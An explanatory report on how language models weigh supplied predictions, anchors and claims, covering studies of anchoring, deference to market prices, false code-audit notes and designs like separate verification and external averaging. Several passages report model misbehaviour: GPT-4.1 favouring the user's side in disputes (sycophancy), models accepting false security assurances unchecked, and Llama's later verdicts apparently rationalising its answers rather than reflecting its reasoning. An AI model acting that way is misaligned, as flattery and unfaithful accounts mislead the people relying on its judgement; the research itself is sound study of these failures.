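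The gap was also smaller when checking was very easy. In one task, a model could check a DNA sequence letter by letter against its complementary strand. This was the only type of science problem where correctly rejecting an answer made a model measurably less likely to use it.

Models can similarly fail to use what they know. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested a Qwen model and a Llama model on questions they could answer correctly alone, but added a text with wrong information. Qwen was right only 8.2% of the time and Llama 12.0%, although both were allowed to use their own knowledge. When each model first wrote notes on how facts in the text compared with what it knew, accuracy rose to 67.0% for Qwen and 32.2% for Llama. This supports making verification a separate step instead of relying on the model to do it unprompted.

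### Tracing a supplied number through the model

Researchers can also find where inside a model a supplied number affects the answer. The model's layers each update a separate internal state for every word or number in the prompt, using information from earlier in the text. Researchers can copy one of these states from one run into another and check whether the answer changes.

Kawada and Kellis did this with Llama-3.1-8B. In the lower layers, the answer depended mainly on the state at the supplied number's position. In the higher layers, it depended more on the state at the position where the model was about to write its answer. The shift came about 79% of the way through the layers, and at 81% in Qwen3-8B, so the supplied number determines the answer late in the model's processing.

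Llama's adoption rate also depended on what the number was for, falling from 85.7% to 33.1% when the prompt attributed the same number to an unrelated problem. Anchoring, in which a number influences the answer merely by being in the prompt, doesn't easily explain this drop, so the result favours the evidence explanation for Llama. But in a Qwen model, the unrelated number got a bigger lift than the proposed answer.

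Huang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite about depth. They traced ten anchoring questions through the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B and concluded that anchoring is shallow, because the states at the anchor's position mattered only before the middle layers. The two results may be compatible, since the anchor's position can stop mattering once later positions have picked up its information. Huang and colleagues also tested anchors, while the other study used proposed answers to arithmetic problems.

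Anchoring doesn't seem to come from a single faulty component. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) ranked components and the connections between them in four Qwen and Llama models by how much they contributed to an anchor's effect. They then measured how well the top-ranked parts accounted for that effect, on a scale from 0 to 1. Connections scored 0.84 to 0.97, while components scored only 0.36 to 0.71.

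High and low anchors shared about two-thirds of their most important connections. The connections found with high anchors also accounted for the effect of low anchors almost as well as those found with low anchors. These sets transferred less well between a raw model and its assistant version. With low anchors, the top 5% of the raw Qwen model's connections recovered 91.7% of the effect, but the set from its assistant version recovered only 29.1%. A developer who weakened these connections to reduce anchoring would need to test the model again after any further training.

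Evidence from inside models also suggests that a model can check a supplied number without using the result. For the sum 4 × 28 + 15, the last digits alone show that the answer must end in 7. That rules out 138 but not 137, although both are wrong. Kawada and Kellis could tell from internal states whether a supplied number passed this last-digit check, with 84% accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B and 75% in Gemma-4-E4B. When they artificially strengthened this signal, Gemma's acceptance of supplied numbers rose from 37% to 53%. Llama's hardly changed, so its answer apparently didn't depend on the check, even though its internal states contained the result.

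A model's later comments on a supplied number may not reveal why the model used that number. In another test, Llama adopted the supplied value on 28 of 60 problems and afterwards called it correct on 29. Kawada and Kellis then altered Llama's internal states so that it never adopted the value. Llama then called the value incorrect on all 60 problems, although the verdicts it gave before answering hadn't changed. The later verdicts seem to have resulted from its answers.

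A simpler method removes parts of the prompt and measures how the output changes, without examining the model's internals. *Anchors in the Machine* split each prompt into four parts: the scene, the comparison question, the request for an estimate and the anchor. It tested all 16 combinations and, for each possible answer between 0 and 100%, averaged how much adding the anchor changed the answer's log-probability. This measure often didn't match the shift in the estimate. In GPT-Neo-125M, for example, higher anchors usually raised the estimate, but the anchor's measured contribution often fell.

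The disagreement can arise because the measure gives all 101 answers equal weight. If an anchor makes high answers more likely and low answers equally less likely, the average contribution is zero even though the estimate rises. The shift in the estimate is the better measure for a developer who wants to know how far the anchor moved the answer.

### How far these results extend

The internal evidence comes entirely from open-weight models, because researchers need access to a model's workings to collect it. Most of it comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the models in *Anchors in the Machine* are older and no larger than 7 billion. The connections that carry an anchor's effect are mostly in the first half of the layers in Llama and in later layers in Qwen, even though the two models are similar.

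The formula has wider support, but its numbers for one use don't carry over to another. Llama-3.3-70B had a power of 0.64 on arithmetic and 0.17 on logic puzzles. For each term in the formula that Kawada and Kellis compared, the particular pairing of model and task explained about half or more of the variation, and a model's size didn't determine how it behaved.

No comparable study covers the strongest current models, which often reason at length before they answer. Gemma-4-31B's results suggest that such reasoning could lead models to adopt fewer wrong answers. Ignoring right answers may be the bigger problem in some of the strongest models, since Claude Opus 5.5 used none of the 15 available corrections in Kim's chemical-plant test.

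The formula also describes a choice between distinct answers, such as 127 and 137, whereas a forecast is a position on a scale. For forecasts, a developer can estimate something similar by fitting the log-odds regression used earlier to find the best weights, but to the model's final answers instead of the outcomes. The coefficient on the model's own estimate then corresponds to the power in the formula. It is best to average several unaided answers first, as when measuring the weight of advice.

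## Prompt wordings meant to secure independent judgement

An *independence instruction* is a sentence that tells a language model to reach its own judgement and not simply adopt a prediction supplied in the prompt. Many models don't simply adopt the prediction even without this instruction. GPT-4.5 returned ForecastBench's market prices almost unchanged, but most models on that benchmark changed the prices too much, and Claude Opus 5.5 apparently ignored a specialist model's label.

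When models defer too much, telling them to judge independently sometimes helps, but no wording has worked reliably. At least seven studies have run the same task with and without an independence instruction or a similar one. None used market prices, most tested only one or two models, and the earliest had only five finance questions. In fault diagnosis, Kim's arbitration instruction prevented some harmful acceptances but caused a larger number of missed corrections. The effect of Liu and Gao's instructions to code auditors did not replicate.

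### Ignore the number

The most direct approach is to tell the model to ignore the supplied prediction. Lou and Sun tested this in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, using questions from an online prediction game, such as what the temperature in Ottawa would be at 1 pm on Sunday. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o a useful fact, such as last Sunday's temperature. On 12 questions they also included a high or low prediction attributed to another player. In one version of the prompt, they told the models that the hints contained an expert's answer and added "please ignore it when you are answering the question".

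The table shows the average anchoring index for these 12 questions, calculated from the study's mean answers.

| Instruction | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Ignore the prediction | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reason step by step | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| State general principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Reflect and revise | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The models came close to copying the prediction under every instruction. But these models are now old, and the "ignore" prompt had flaws. It described the other player as an expert, which is a reason to use the prediction. The word "it" in the prompt could also refer to all the hints, including the useful fact.

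Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a firmer warning: "Disregard any prior scores, attempt numbers, or revision metadata." They tried it on the summary whose average grade had fallen by 0.43 when the prompt included a block with an earlier score. With the warning, the grade fell by 0.46, though it no longer rose with the earlier score. The grade may still have dropped because the block implied that the text had failed before.

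The warning also raised the grade from 4.25 to 4.50 when the prompt contained no history. With the history, it raised the grade from 3.82 to 4.04, and a developer who looked only at those two grades might conclude that the warning had removed half of the history's effect. Any test of such an instruction therefore needs a version of the prompt that has the instruction but not the number.

The same warning worked better when GPT-4.1 classified marketing messages. It removed the 7.8-point loss of accuracy that deliberately wrong labels had caused (the 95% interval for the remaining change ran from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6). The older classifier's mistakes still lowered the share of errors that GPT-4.1 corrected, from 29.7% to 22.5%, but by less than they had without the warning. Because every label was wrong, these tests don't measure how many correct labels the warning would have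 made GPT-4.1 reject.

An instruction can also reduce a model's average bias without restoring the answers the model would have given if it had not seen the biasing information. Christian and Mazor (2026) found this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, using personal details instead of predictions. They asked GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender.

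GPT-4.1's answers with and without these details differed by an average of 3.9 on the log-odds scale. The difference rose to 4.6 when the prompt told the model to ignore the details, and to 9.2 when it asked what the model would have decided if it hadn't known them. Both instructions partly reduced the average differences between groups, but they moved individual answers further from the ones GPT-4.1 gave when the prompt omitted the details. In a separate test with 60 disputes, GPT-4.1 tended to favour the user's side, and telling it not to be sycophantic made it favour the other side instead.

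Jhang found a smaller overshoot in newer models. The models read about a situation and what happened next, then estimated how likely that outcome had been. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at a high reasoning setting, gave estimates about three points lower when the prompt included the outcome than when it didn't. Adding an instruction to set the outcome aside lowered its estimates by almost another point and Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 3.9 points.

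A model told to ignore a number in its prompt can correct by the right amount only if it can estimate what it would have answered without the number. Christian and Mazor conclude that language models, like people, are bad at this. The instruction may therefore move the answer too little or too far away from the number.

### Reason step by step

Asking for reasoning before the answer might make the model consider evidence other than the supplied number. On Kapetanovic and colleagues' summary, this backfired. When GPT-4.1 had to assess each criterion separately before grading, the drop caused by the history grew from 0.43 to 0.63. The grade also followed the earlier score more closely, rising by 0.51 for each point of that score instead of 0.27.

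Longer hidden reasoning did not reliably reduce the effect of an irrelevant number either, in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026). The study gave seven models management scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark. The number pulled every model's answers towards itself, by an average of 16% of the answer scale.

However, the models didn't reason for long. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of about 620 of the 8,192 tokens it could have used, and GPT-5.1 used about 118 at every setting above zero. Models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens might behave differently.

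Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This might help if it makes a model take into account what each number refers to. The anchors' influence fell on all five anchoring questions, but only by about a tenth on average, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The instruction is easy to add, but nobody has checked whether it also weakens the influence of useful numbers.

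Reasoning helps much more when there is something to calculate. Jhang gave four models, including Qwen3-8B, probability problems with exact answers. Asking for a short calculation first cut the average error from 5.1 to 0.8 percentage points. Comparison can also help. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, models became far more accurate when they first wrote notes comparing a misleading text with their own knowledge. A prompt should probably specify the calculation or comparison, since a model told only to "think step by step" can still reason its way to the supplied number.

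### Reflect and revise

Asking the model to review its first answer might catch an answer that is too close to the supplied number. The direct evidence is old and weak. In Lou and Sun's study, a reflection prompt barely changed the anchoring index.

A review can also make matters worse, as it did when Cohen and Hage-Youssef challenged Claude Haiku 4.5's recommended prices. Asking about the evidence without repeating the number is probably safer.

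### Give several estimates

People can improve a guess by making several and averaging them, because some errors cancel out. Asking a language model for several estimates might also stop it from settling on the number in the prompt. In Jhang's study, published in November 2026, some prompts asked for five estimates with a weight for each, and Jhang used their weighted average as the model's answer.

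In the anchoring tests, this wording greatly reduced the shift in Qwen3-8B's answers towards numbers labelled random, but increased the shift in gpt-oss-120b's. The models also differed in how they responded when Jhang labelled the same numbers reliable. A stronger response to the "reliable" label would not have meant better answers, because the numbers were just as wrong under either label.

Asking for several estimates can also make a model give less weight to correct information. In one test, the prompt stated that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking gpt-oss-120b for five estimates instead of one lowered its answer by another 10.7 points. Of the 45 tests Jhang planned in advance for the main experiment, only this one had an effect clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set as meaningful. On the same test, asking for five estimates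 reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by 4.2 points.

In a follow-up with four smaller models, Jhang compared four prompts on two kinds of problem. One required updating a probability with Bayes' rule, and the other required taking a weighted average of two groups' rates. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Prompt | Bayes' rule | Average of two groups |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
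| Short calculation, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Asking for weights increased the error on both problems. A plain average of the same estimates had almost the same error as the weighted average, so the request for weights must have changed the models' estimates themselves.

Five estimates in one reply aren't independent, because the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context. Separate calls avoid this, but if every call includes the supplied number, averaging the estimates can't remove any bias toward that number that they all share.

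### Show opposing numbers

Lou and Sun had more success when they showed GPT-4 the high and low predictions together. The idea comes from advice that people may avoid fixing on one number by gathering information from several angles. On eight of the 12 questions, GPT-4's answer with both predictions was very close to its answer with neither. On what appears to be the Ottawa question, it answered 68°F with neither and 68.5°F with both.

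On those eight questions, the two predictions lay on either side of GPT-4's unaided answer. On the other four, both predictions were higher than the unaided answer, and GPT-4's answer stayed high. For one question, it answered 6 with no prediction, 9 or 11.7 with one, and 10 with both. GPT-4 therefore seems to have chosen a value between the predictions instead of resisting them. The Ottawa result fits either explanation, because 68°F was both last Sunday's temperature and the midpoint of the two predictions, 60°F and 76°F.

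Inventing an opposing number thus works only if the midpoint of the two numbers happens to be near the right answer. Two genuine forecasts are more useful, since their errors may partly cancel. But a program can average those without a language model, and unlike the models in Kawada and Kellis's experiments, it won't be affected by their order.

### Use the number as a starting point

The wording with the best evidence for market prices doesn't ask for independence. It tells the model to start from the price and change it where the evidence justifies doing so. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, call this *market-conditioned prompting*. (The first author is not the Kim who studied fault diagnosis.)

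The study used 856 Kalshi markets on whether a company would say a particular word, such as "tariff", in its next earnings call, when executives discuss results with investors. The markets covered 70 calls. Seven days before each call, GPT-5.1 received the transcript of the company's previous call and up to 100 news items.

In one condition, the prompt also included the market price as plain context. In another, the prompt included an explanation that the price reflected traders' collective expectations, a question about whether it was too high, too low or fair, and the instruction "When uncertain, lean toward market price".

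| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 without the price | 0.1991 | 0.0928 |
| GPT-5.1 with the price as plain context | 0.1674 | 0.0705 |
| GPT-5.1 with market-conditioned prompting | 0.1470 | 0.0514 |
| Market price | 0.1402 | 0.0651 |
| 70% market price, 30% market-conditioned forecast | 0.1392 | 0.0666 |

When the prompt included the market price as plain context, GPT-5.1 achieved 54% of the improvement it would have made by copying the price. Market-conditioned prompting raised this to 88%. The resulting forecasts were better calibrated than the market price but less accurate.

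Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to GPT-5.1 reasoning about the price and revising it. But the new prompt also encouraged deference, ending with "The market is often right". Because the price was more accurate than GPT-5.1, just moving closer to it would have improved the score. Researchers could find out which part of the prompt mattered by testing the question of whether the price was too high or low separately from the advice to lean towards it. Small changes in phrasing may matter less, since *LLM-as-a-Prophet* found that most models' calibration stayed stable when it varied the wording of its prompts.

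The market-conditioned forecast and the market price were on opposite sides of 50% in 70 markets, and the price was closer to the outcome in 42 of them. Where the price was between 50 and 70%, GPT-5.1's forecast was closer in 22 of 38 disagreements, but a fair coin would do at least that well about one time in five. Outside that range, its forecast was closer in only six of 32. There is therefore little reason to overrule a confident market, and it is plausible but unproven that overruling an uncertain one would help.

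Kim and colleagues then mixed the two forecasts outside the model:

final forecast = 0.7 × market price + 0.3 × market-conditioned forecast

If the price is 45% and the market-conditioned forecast is 80%, the mixture is 55.5%. They chose the weight of 0.7 on a separate set of markets, and weights from 0.6 to 0.8 worked about equally well. The mixture's Brier score was 0.1392, slightly better than the price's 0.1402. (One sentence in the paper gives the price's score as 0.1441, but its tables all give 0.1402.)

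These scores also reveal how far GPT-5.1 typically moved from the price. For a 70/30 mixture, the earlier rule for the Brier score of a simple average becomes

mixture's score = 0.7 × price's score + 0.3 × forecast's score − 0.7 × 0.3 × mean squared gap

where the gap is the difference between the price and the market-conditioned forecast. Solving for the mean squared gap gives about 0.0145, which corresponds to a typical gap of 12 percentage points. GPT-5.1 was therefore not just copying the price. The same formula implies that a simple average of the two would have scored 0.1400, almost the same as the price alone.

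The mixture's lead over the price could easily be luck. The standard error of the lead, estimated roughly from the typical gap, is about 0.0009, nearly as large as the lead. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because words from the same earnings call are related.

Still, the weight of 0.7 is close to the 0.67 that *AIA Forecaster* reported for heavily traded markets. But mixing doesn't always help. On ForecastBench market questions left out of the fit, the AIA team's mixture did worse than its system alone.

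### An annotated prompt

The prompt below applies these results to the question about interest rates. Its figures are invented, and it assumes that the market has been more accurate than the model. If the source were less accurate than the model, the instruction to keep the source's number would make the forecasts worse.

| Part | Example text | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Source | "On 1 March, the prediction market's price for a rate cut was 70%." | **Tested on other tasks.** Labels change how much models defer, so this one should be accurate. "Verified" is risky unless someone has checked the number. |
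| Track record | "On 300 past questions about interest rates, this market's Brier score was 0.12. Your forecasts without the price scored 0.18." | **Tested on other tasks.** Recent models usually chose the better of two predictors when they saw clear records. Nobody seems to have tested this with market prices. |
| Information it had | "Traders had seen the news up to 1 March. The articles below are from 2 to 9 March." | **Untested as a prompt.** The reason for including it is that a model has most to add when its evidence is newer than the price. |
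| What to add | "Start from 70%. Decide whether the newer articles show that this is too high, too low or about right." | **Tested with market prices.** A prompt with a similar instruction improved GPT-5.1's Brier score from 0.167 to 0.147 on one type of market. |
| When to keep the number | "If the articles give no specific reason to change it, answer 70%." | **Tested only in combination.** The same prompt included a milder version, so its separate effect is unknown. |
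| Answer format | "List the facts that changed your estimate, then give one probability." | **Partly tested.** One estimate was more accurate than several weighted ones on Bayes' rule problems, but not on averages of two groups. Listing the facts is untested here, but it lets a person check them. |

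## Designs that do not depend on the model resisting the number

Prompting alone relies on the model to give a supplied number the right weight. A developer can instead control whether the model receives the number, when it receives it, and how it may use it. Each of these designs has a drawback, such as extra calls, a need for past data or lost information.

### Withhold the number

Withholding the number from the prompt prevents the model from copying it. It also keeps the model's errors more independent of the other source's, which matters if a program will combine the two forecasts later.

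Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, measured this on 4,974 questions with known outcomes. Four open-weight models from the gpt-oss and Llama families forecast the outcomes without web search, both with and without an external forecast in the prompt. The external forecasts came from markets, forecasting crowds and statistical models.

| | Forecast withheld | Forecast shown |
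|---|---|---|
| Models' own Brier score | 0.102 | 0.098 |
| Average distance from the external forecast | 12.6 points | 7.2 points |
| Correlation with the external forecast | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Improvement available from combining the two | 0.0015 | 0.0007 |

Seeing the external forecast made the models more accurate but halved how much their forecasts could improve it when the two were combined. This suggests that a model should see the number if its answer is final, but not if a program will combine the two forecasts. However, the external forecast, corrected for systematic errors, scored 0.076 on its own (lower is better), compared with 0.098 for the models that saw it, so it would have been the better choice for anyone who wanted a single answer.

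Withholding the number from the model wastes information if no later step uses it. If the model searches the web, withholding the number may also remove useful news. Tao and colleagues had to hide 6.5% of their search results to keep the model from seeing the market's price.

### Ask for an estimate first

Another option is to let the model forecast alone and then reveal the number. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues tried this in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), using GPT-4 and Claude 2 on 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament. Each model forecast every question three times. After each forecast, it received the human crowd's median and could revise. The researchers told the model that crowds are hard to beat but sometimes wrong, and asked it to balance the two risks.

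| Model | First forecast | After seeing the median | Average of first forecast and median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

*Brier scores.*

Both models improved, and both moved further when the median was further from their first forecast. But a simple average did slightly better than the models' revisions. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison. Their test also treated the 93 forecasts from each model as independent, although they covered only 31 questions, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-values (0.011 and 0.001) suggest.

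Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with current models. The closest recent evidence is a trading simulation by Tao and colleagues, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash could see the market price. The model kept about half of its disagreement with the market and seldom copied the price. Its Brier score improved by 0.018 but was 0.010 worse than the market's. When four models forecast without seeing the price, an equal average of their mean forecast and the price scored 0.006 worse than the market. Averaging outside the model was again slightly better, but the comparison is rough because it compares one model with four.

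If a developer asks for the model's own estimate before showing it a prediction, the model may then hold to that estimate too firmly or abandon it too easily. The models Kim tested missed even more corrections when they could see an earlier diagnosis, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 often abandoned its own price estimate after a single challenge. This design also needs a second call or a longer conversation, but it gives the developer a record of the model's own estimate.

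### Combine the forecasts outside the model

A program can combine the two forecasts with a fixed weight, as Kim and colleagues did when they gave the market price a 70% weight. The model then cannot rely too heavily on the number or ignore it.

Tiwari and colleagues show that a less accurate forecast can still help if its disagreements with the better one tend to correct the better one's errors. An operator can check this with three figures from past questions, namely the two Brier scores and the mean squared gap between the forecasts. Their condition can be rewritten as

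best weight on the weaker source = ½ − (difference in Brier scores) / (2 × mean squared gap)

Giving the weaker source some weight helps only if the mean squared gap between the two sources' predictions is larger than the difference in their Brier scores. Averaging the two equally beats using the better source alone only if that gap is more than twice the difference.

In the data from Tao and colleagues, the market scored 0.199 and the mean of the four models scored 0.224. The scores of their mixtures imply a mean squared gap of about 0.026 between the two, so the best weight on the models was ½ − 0.025/0.052, or about 2%. This explains why even a mixture with 80% of its weight on the market did no better than the market alone.

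Giving two forecasts equal weight is a poor default when one source is much more accurate. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the models' Brier scores, where lower is better, were 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as those of a prediction market on the same date. If a market scores 0.10 and a model 0.20, the equal-weight average of their forecasts beats the market only if the forecasts typically differ by more than 45 percentage points.

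The market isn't always the better source. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) combined a flu market with an established ensemble of flu forecasts. The best mixture by Brier score gave the market no weight.

Tiwari and colleagues also built a system that learns its weights from earlier questions. It fits one set of weights for each source of external forecasts and one overall set. It returns the external forecast unchanged until 150 outcomes are known in total. After that, it relies mostly on the overall set for any source with 50 or fewer known outcomes.

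The system's Brier score was 0.0732, 3% better than the corrected external forecast's 0.0757, even though its best model alone scored 25% worse than the external forecast. The improvement was clear on Manifold and on the forecasting platform INFER, but not on Polymarket. The total weight on the models averaged 20% in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation and 3% in the quarter with the most. Language models may therefore add more to a market's forecast when fewer people participate.

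On 1,173 later questions set aside as a check, the improvement was 0.0023, close to the original result. But the 95% interval runs from −0.0004 to 0.0049, so the improvement could be due to chance. The models were also fairly weak and had no access to news. A model with search might deserve more weight, but an operator would have to refit that weight, and again whenever the model or the market changes.

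### Verify the claim in a separate call

Averaging doesn't work for a claim that is either true or false, such as "this value is checked on line 12", but the model can compare the claim with the code. Liu and Gao studied whether models do this when they audit code for security flaws.

The researchers used 916 pairs of functions, each with a flawed version and its repaired version. They wrote an analysis program that produced notes on whether each operation had a protective check, then made some of the notes false. False assurances described a missing check in the flawed version as present, and false alarms described an existing check in the repaired version as missing. A careful reader of the function could refute either claim. Eleven model configurations from four vendors carried out 16,572 audits.

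Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points in the two configurations tested on this. Deepseek-chat found 75% of flawed functions with true notes but only 64% with false assurances about the same operations. False alarms raised its accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because they led it to look for the check, which it then found.

Accuracy alone can hide this difference, because a model that calls almost everything vulnerable can't move much further in that direction. The researchers therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes:

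asymmetry = shift towards "safe" after assurances − shift towards "vulnerable" after alarms

They fixed this analysis before testing seven more models. On average, false assurances moved those models' verdicts 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The mean asymmetry was 0.16 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.24). It was positive for every model except Kimi K2.6, which called most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes.

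Models accepted false assurances mostly because they didn't check them, rather than because they couldn't. During audits, deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers and false assurances in only 28%. When asked in a separate call to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. Kawada and Kellis found a similar gap between checking a claim and using it in logic puzzles.

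Relabelling each assurance as a claim "to verify" did not reliably improve deepseek-chat's accuracy when the assurances were false. Accuracy rose from 64% to 82% on 83 functions, but the same functions had been used to choose this wording from four candidates. On 66 new functions, it rose only from 38% to 45%, which is within the margin of error. Printing the cited line of code beside the claim didn't help, even though the line contradicted the claim. Removing all assurances made the model miss more flaws when the notes were true.

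The researchers then developed new designs on one set of functions and tested the best on another. In the best design, a first call checks every claim and quotes the line of code that decides it. The audit then receives a list of the claims that the code contradicts and a separate list of the remaining claims, with any unconfirmed ones marked.

| Model | Accuracy with false assurances, plain notes | With separate verification | p-value |
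|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 54% | 66% | 0.002 |
| qwen-plus | 78% | 84% | 0.13 |

With true notes, verification didn't change deepseek-chat's accuracy. Qwen-plus's detection of flawed functions fell by 5 points, but the drop was not significant. Listing the contradicted claims seems to matter, because silently deleting them helped only about half as much on the development set.

The 12-point gain for deepseek-chat may overstate how well verification undoes the effect of false assurances. On the same test set, they lowered the model's accuracy by only about 6 points compared with true notes. Every function with a false assurance was flawed, so a notice that the claimed check doesn't exist also points towards the flaw. The study didn't test false assurances about functions that were safe for another reason, where such a notice might cause a false alarm.

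Liu and Gao also tried a decide-first version, in which the model audited the function without notes, then saw them and reconsidered. It was told to change its verdict only if a note it had confirmed in the code gave a concrete reason to. This was the only design that made true notes measurably useful, raising accuracy by 5 points. It also raised accuracy with false assurances by about 5 points, and adding verification increased that gain to only 6. Liu and Gao tested this version only on the development set, so the benefit could shrink on new functions, as the benefit of relabelling the assurances did.

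Separate verification doubles the number of calls and needs something to check the claim against. No document can refute a market price of 70%, but a second call could check the price's date and whether the market's question has the same deadline and conditions as the one the model is answering. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Limit or train the revisions

Some supplied predictions are whole series, such as sales forecasts for each of the next 12 weeks. Time-series models extrapolate well from past numbers, but most can't process text, such as news that a factory is about to close. Several researchers have therefore had a language model use such text to revise the numerical forecast.

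Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Training Recipes for Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting*, tested eight language models with forecasts from Google's TimesFM-2.5. (This is a different Liu from the one who studied code auditing.) The table shows average errors for some of the models. A forecast that repeats the last seasonal cycle has an error of 1, and lower is better.

| Language model | Alone | Revising TimesFM | Averaged with TimesFM |
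|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.843 | 0.783 | 0.760 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.930 | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Qwen-3-VL-32B | 0.947 | 0.915 | 0.795 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.807 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.486 | 0.877 | – |
| Gemma 3 4B, after training | – | 0.738 | – |

The unrevised TimesFM forecast had an error of 0.788. Of the eight untrained models, only GPT-5 improved on it by revising, and only slightly. Averaging did at least as well as revising for each model tested both ways, but revising did better for GPT-5 and GPT-OSS on squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily.

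Training changed the result. Liu and colleagues had a larger model write five revisions of each forecast and trained Gemma on up to three of the revisions that improved it. If none did, they trained Gemma to return the forecast unchanged. A second training stage rewarded Gemma for improving on TimesFM. After training, Gemma's error was 6% lower than TimesFM's, and 4% lower on 11 variables it hadn't trained on.

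Training on examples with no useful revision was important. In one sample, none of the five revisions helped in 29% of cases. When Gemma was trained only on the cases that were easiest to improve, its 99th-percentile error was 3.70, worse than TimesFM's 2.62. Adding the hard cases and those with no useful revision lowered the error to 1.74. The fully trained model left about a fifth of forecasts unchanged.

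Training needs a large set of past forecasts with outcomes and a model whose weights the developer can change. It may not be worth the trouble, since the trained model's error on the 11 new variables was 0.746, while averaging Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts with TimesFM's gave 0.742.

Another approach, which takes fewer resources, is to restrict what the language model can change. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) describes letting the model adjust a forecast only through predefined functions, which makes each change easier to reproduce. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as Forecasting Planner*, go further and don't let the language model write any numbers. The time-series model generates several possible continuations, and the language model ranks them and scores completed forecasts against the text. A search procedure uses these scores to decide which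 continuations to extend.

This design matched or beat the unrevised forecast in all 16 combinations of language model, time-series model and benchmark. Errors fell by 1 to 6% on one benchmark and by up to 60% on the other. The second comparison favoured the new system, because the unrevised forecast was a single random sample, whereas the new system chose from 64 samples and tended to pick one near the middle. Choosing a central sample would probably have reduced the error even without a language model. In one test, replacing the language model's ranking with the time-series model's own scores improved the result.

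The restriction protects against bad text. Adding misleading sentences from other tasks raised errors by 20 to 29% for language models that wrote their own forecasts but by only 2% for this system. However, the system can't choose a future that the time-series model never generates, such as a sudden drop to zero when a factory closes. It is also slow, making more than 100 language-model calls and typically taking 80 to 120 seconds per forecast.

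A similar restriction for probabilities would let the model move a market price by at most 10 percentage points. This would limit the expected harm from a baseless change to 0.01 on the Brier score, but the cap is untested and would block large changes that the evidence justifies.

### Choosing a design

The choice depends on how accurate each source is, how much their information overlaps and what each kind of error costs.

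1. **Score both sources on the same past questions.** Withhold the supplied number from the model when doing this. With fewer than about 150 outcomes, use the source with the better record on similar questions, or an equal average if there is no reason to prefer either.

2. **Calculate the best weight on the weaker source.** If it is zero or negative, use the better source alone. When that is the supplied number, a program can return it without calling the model.

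3. **If the weight is positive, keep the number out of the prompt and combine the forecasts in code.** Then check on later questions that the mixture beats both the better source and an equal average.

4. **Show the model the number if it has to interpret or update it.** For example, the model may have news that is more recent than the price. Limit how far it can move the number, or train it if there is enough data, and compare its answers with the unrevised number.

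5. **Verify claims separately if the model can check them against evidence.** If checking everything costs too much, start with assurances whose acceptance would do the most harm.

The table applies the second and third steps to a market price with a Brier score of 0.15. The figures are invented.

| Model's Brier score | Mean squared gap | Equal average scores | Best weight on the model | Design |
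|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.145 | 38% | Average the two |
| 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.155 | 17% | Mix with a fitted weight |
| 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.163 | None | Return the price |
| 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.130 | 100% | Use the model alone |

The model is equally accurate in the second and third rows, but its forecasts are closer to the price in one than in the other. The smaller gap suggests more overlap with the price, in which case the forecasts add nothing to it.

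The system should use the costs of errors to choose an action, not to adjust the probability. Suppose a specialist model raises an alarm about a machine and the language model rejects it. In past cases like this, the fault was real 20% of the time. If missing a fault costs nine times as much as a needless inspection, inspecting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 1/(1 + 9) = 10%. The system should therefore order the inspection, even though the language model is right about four out of five such alarms.
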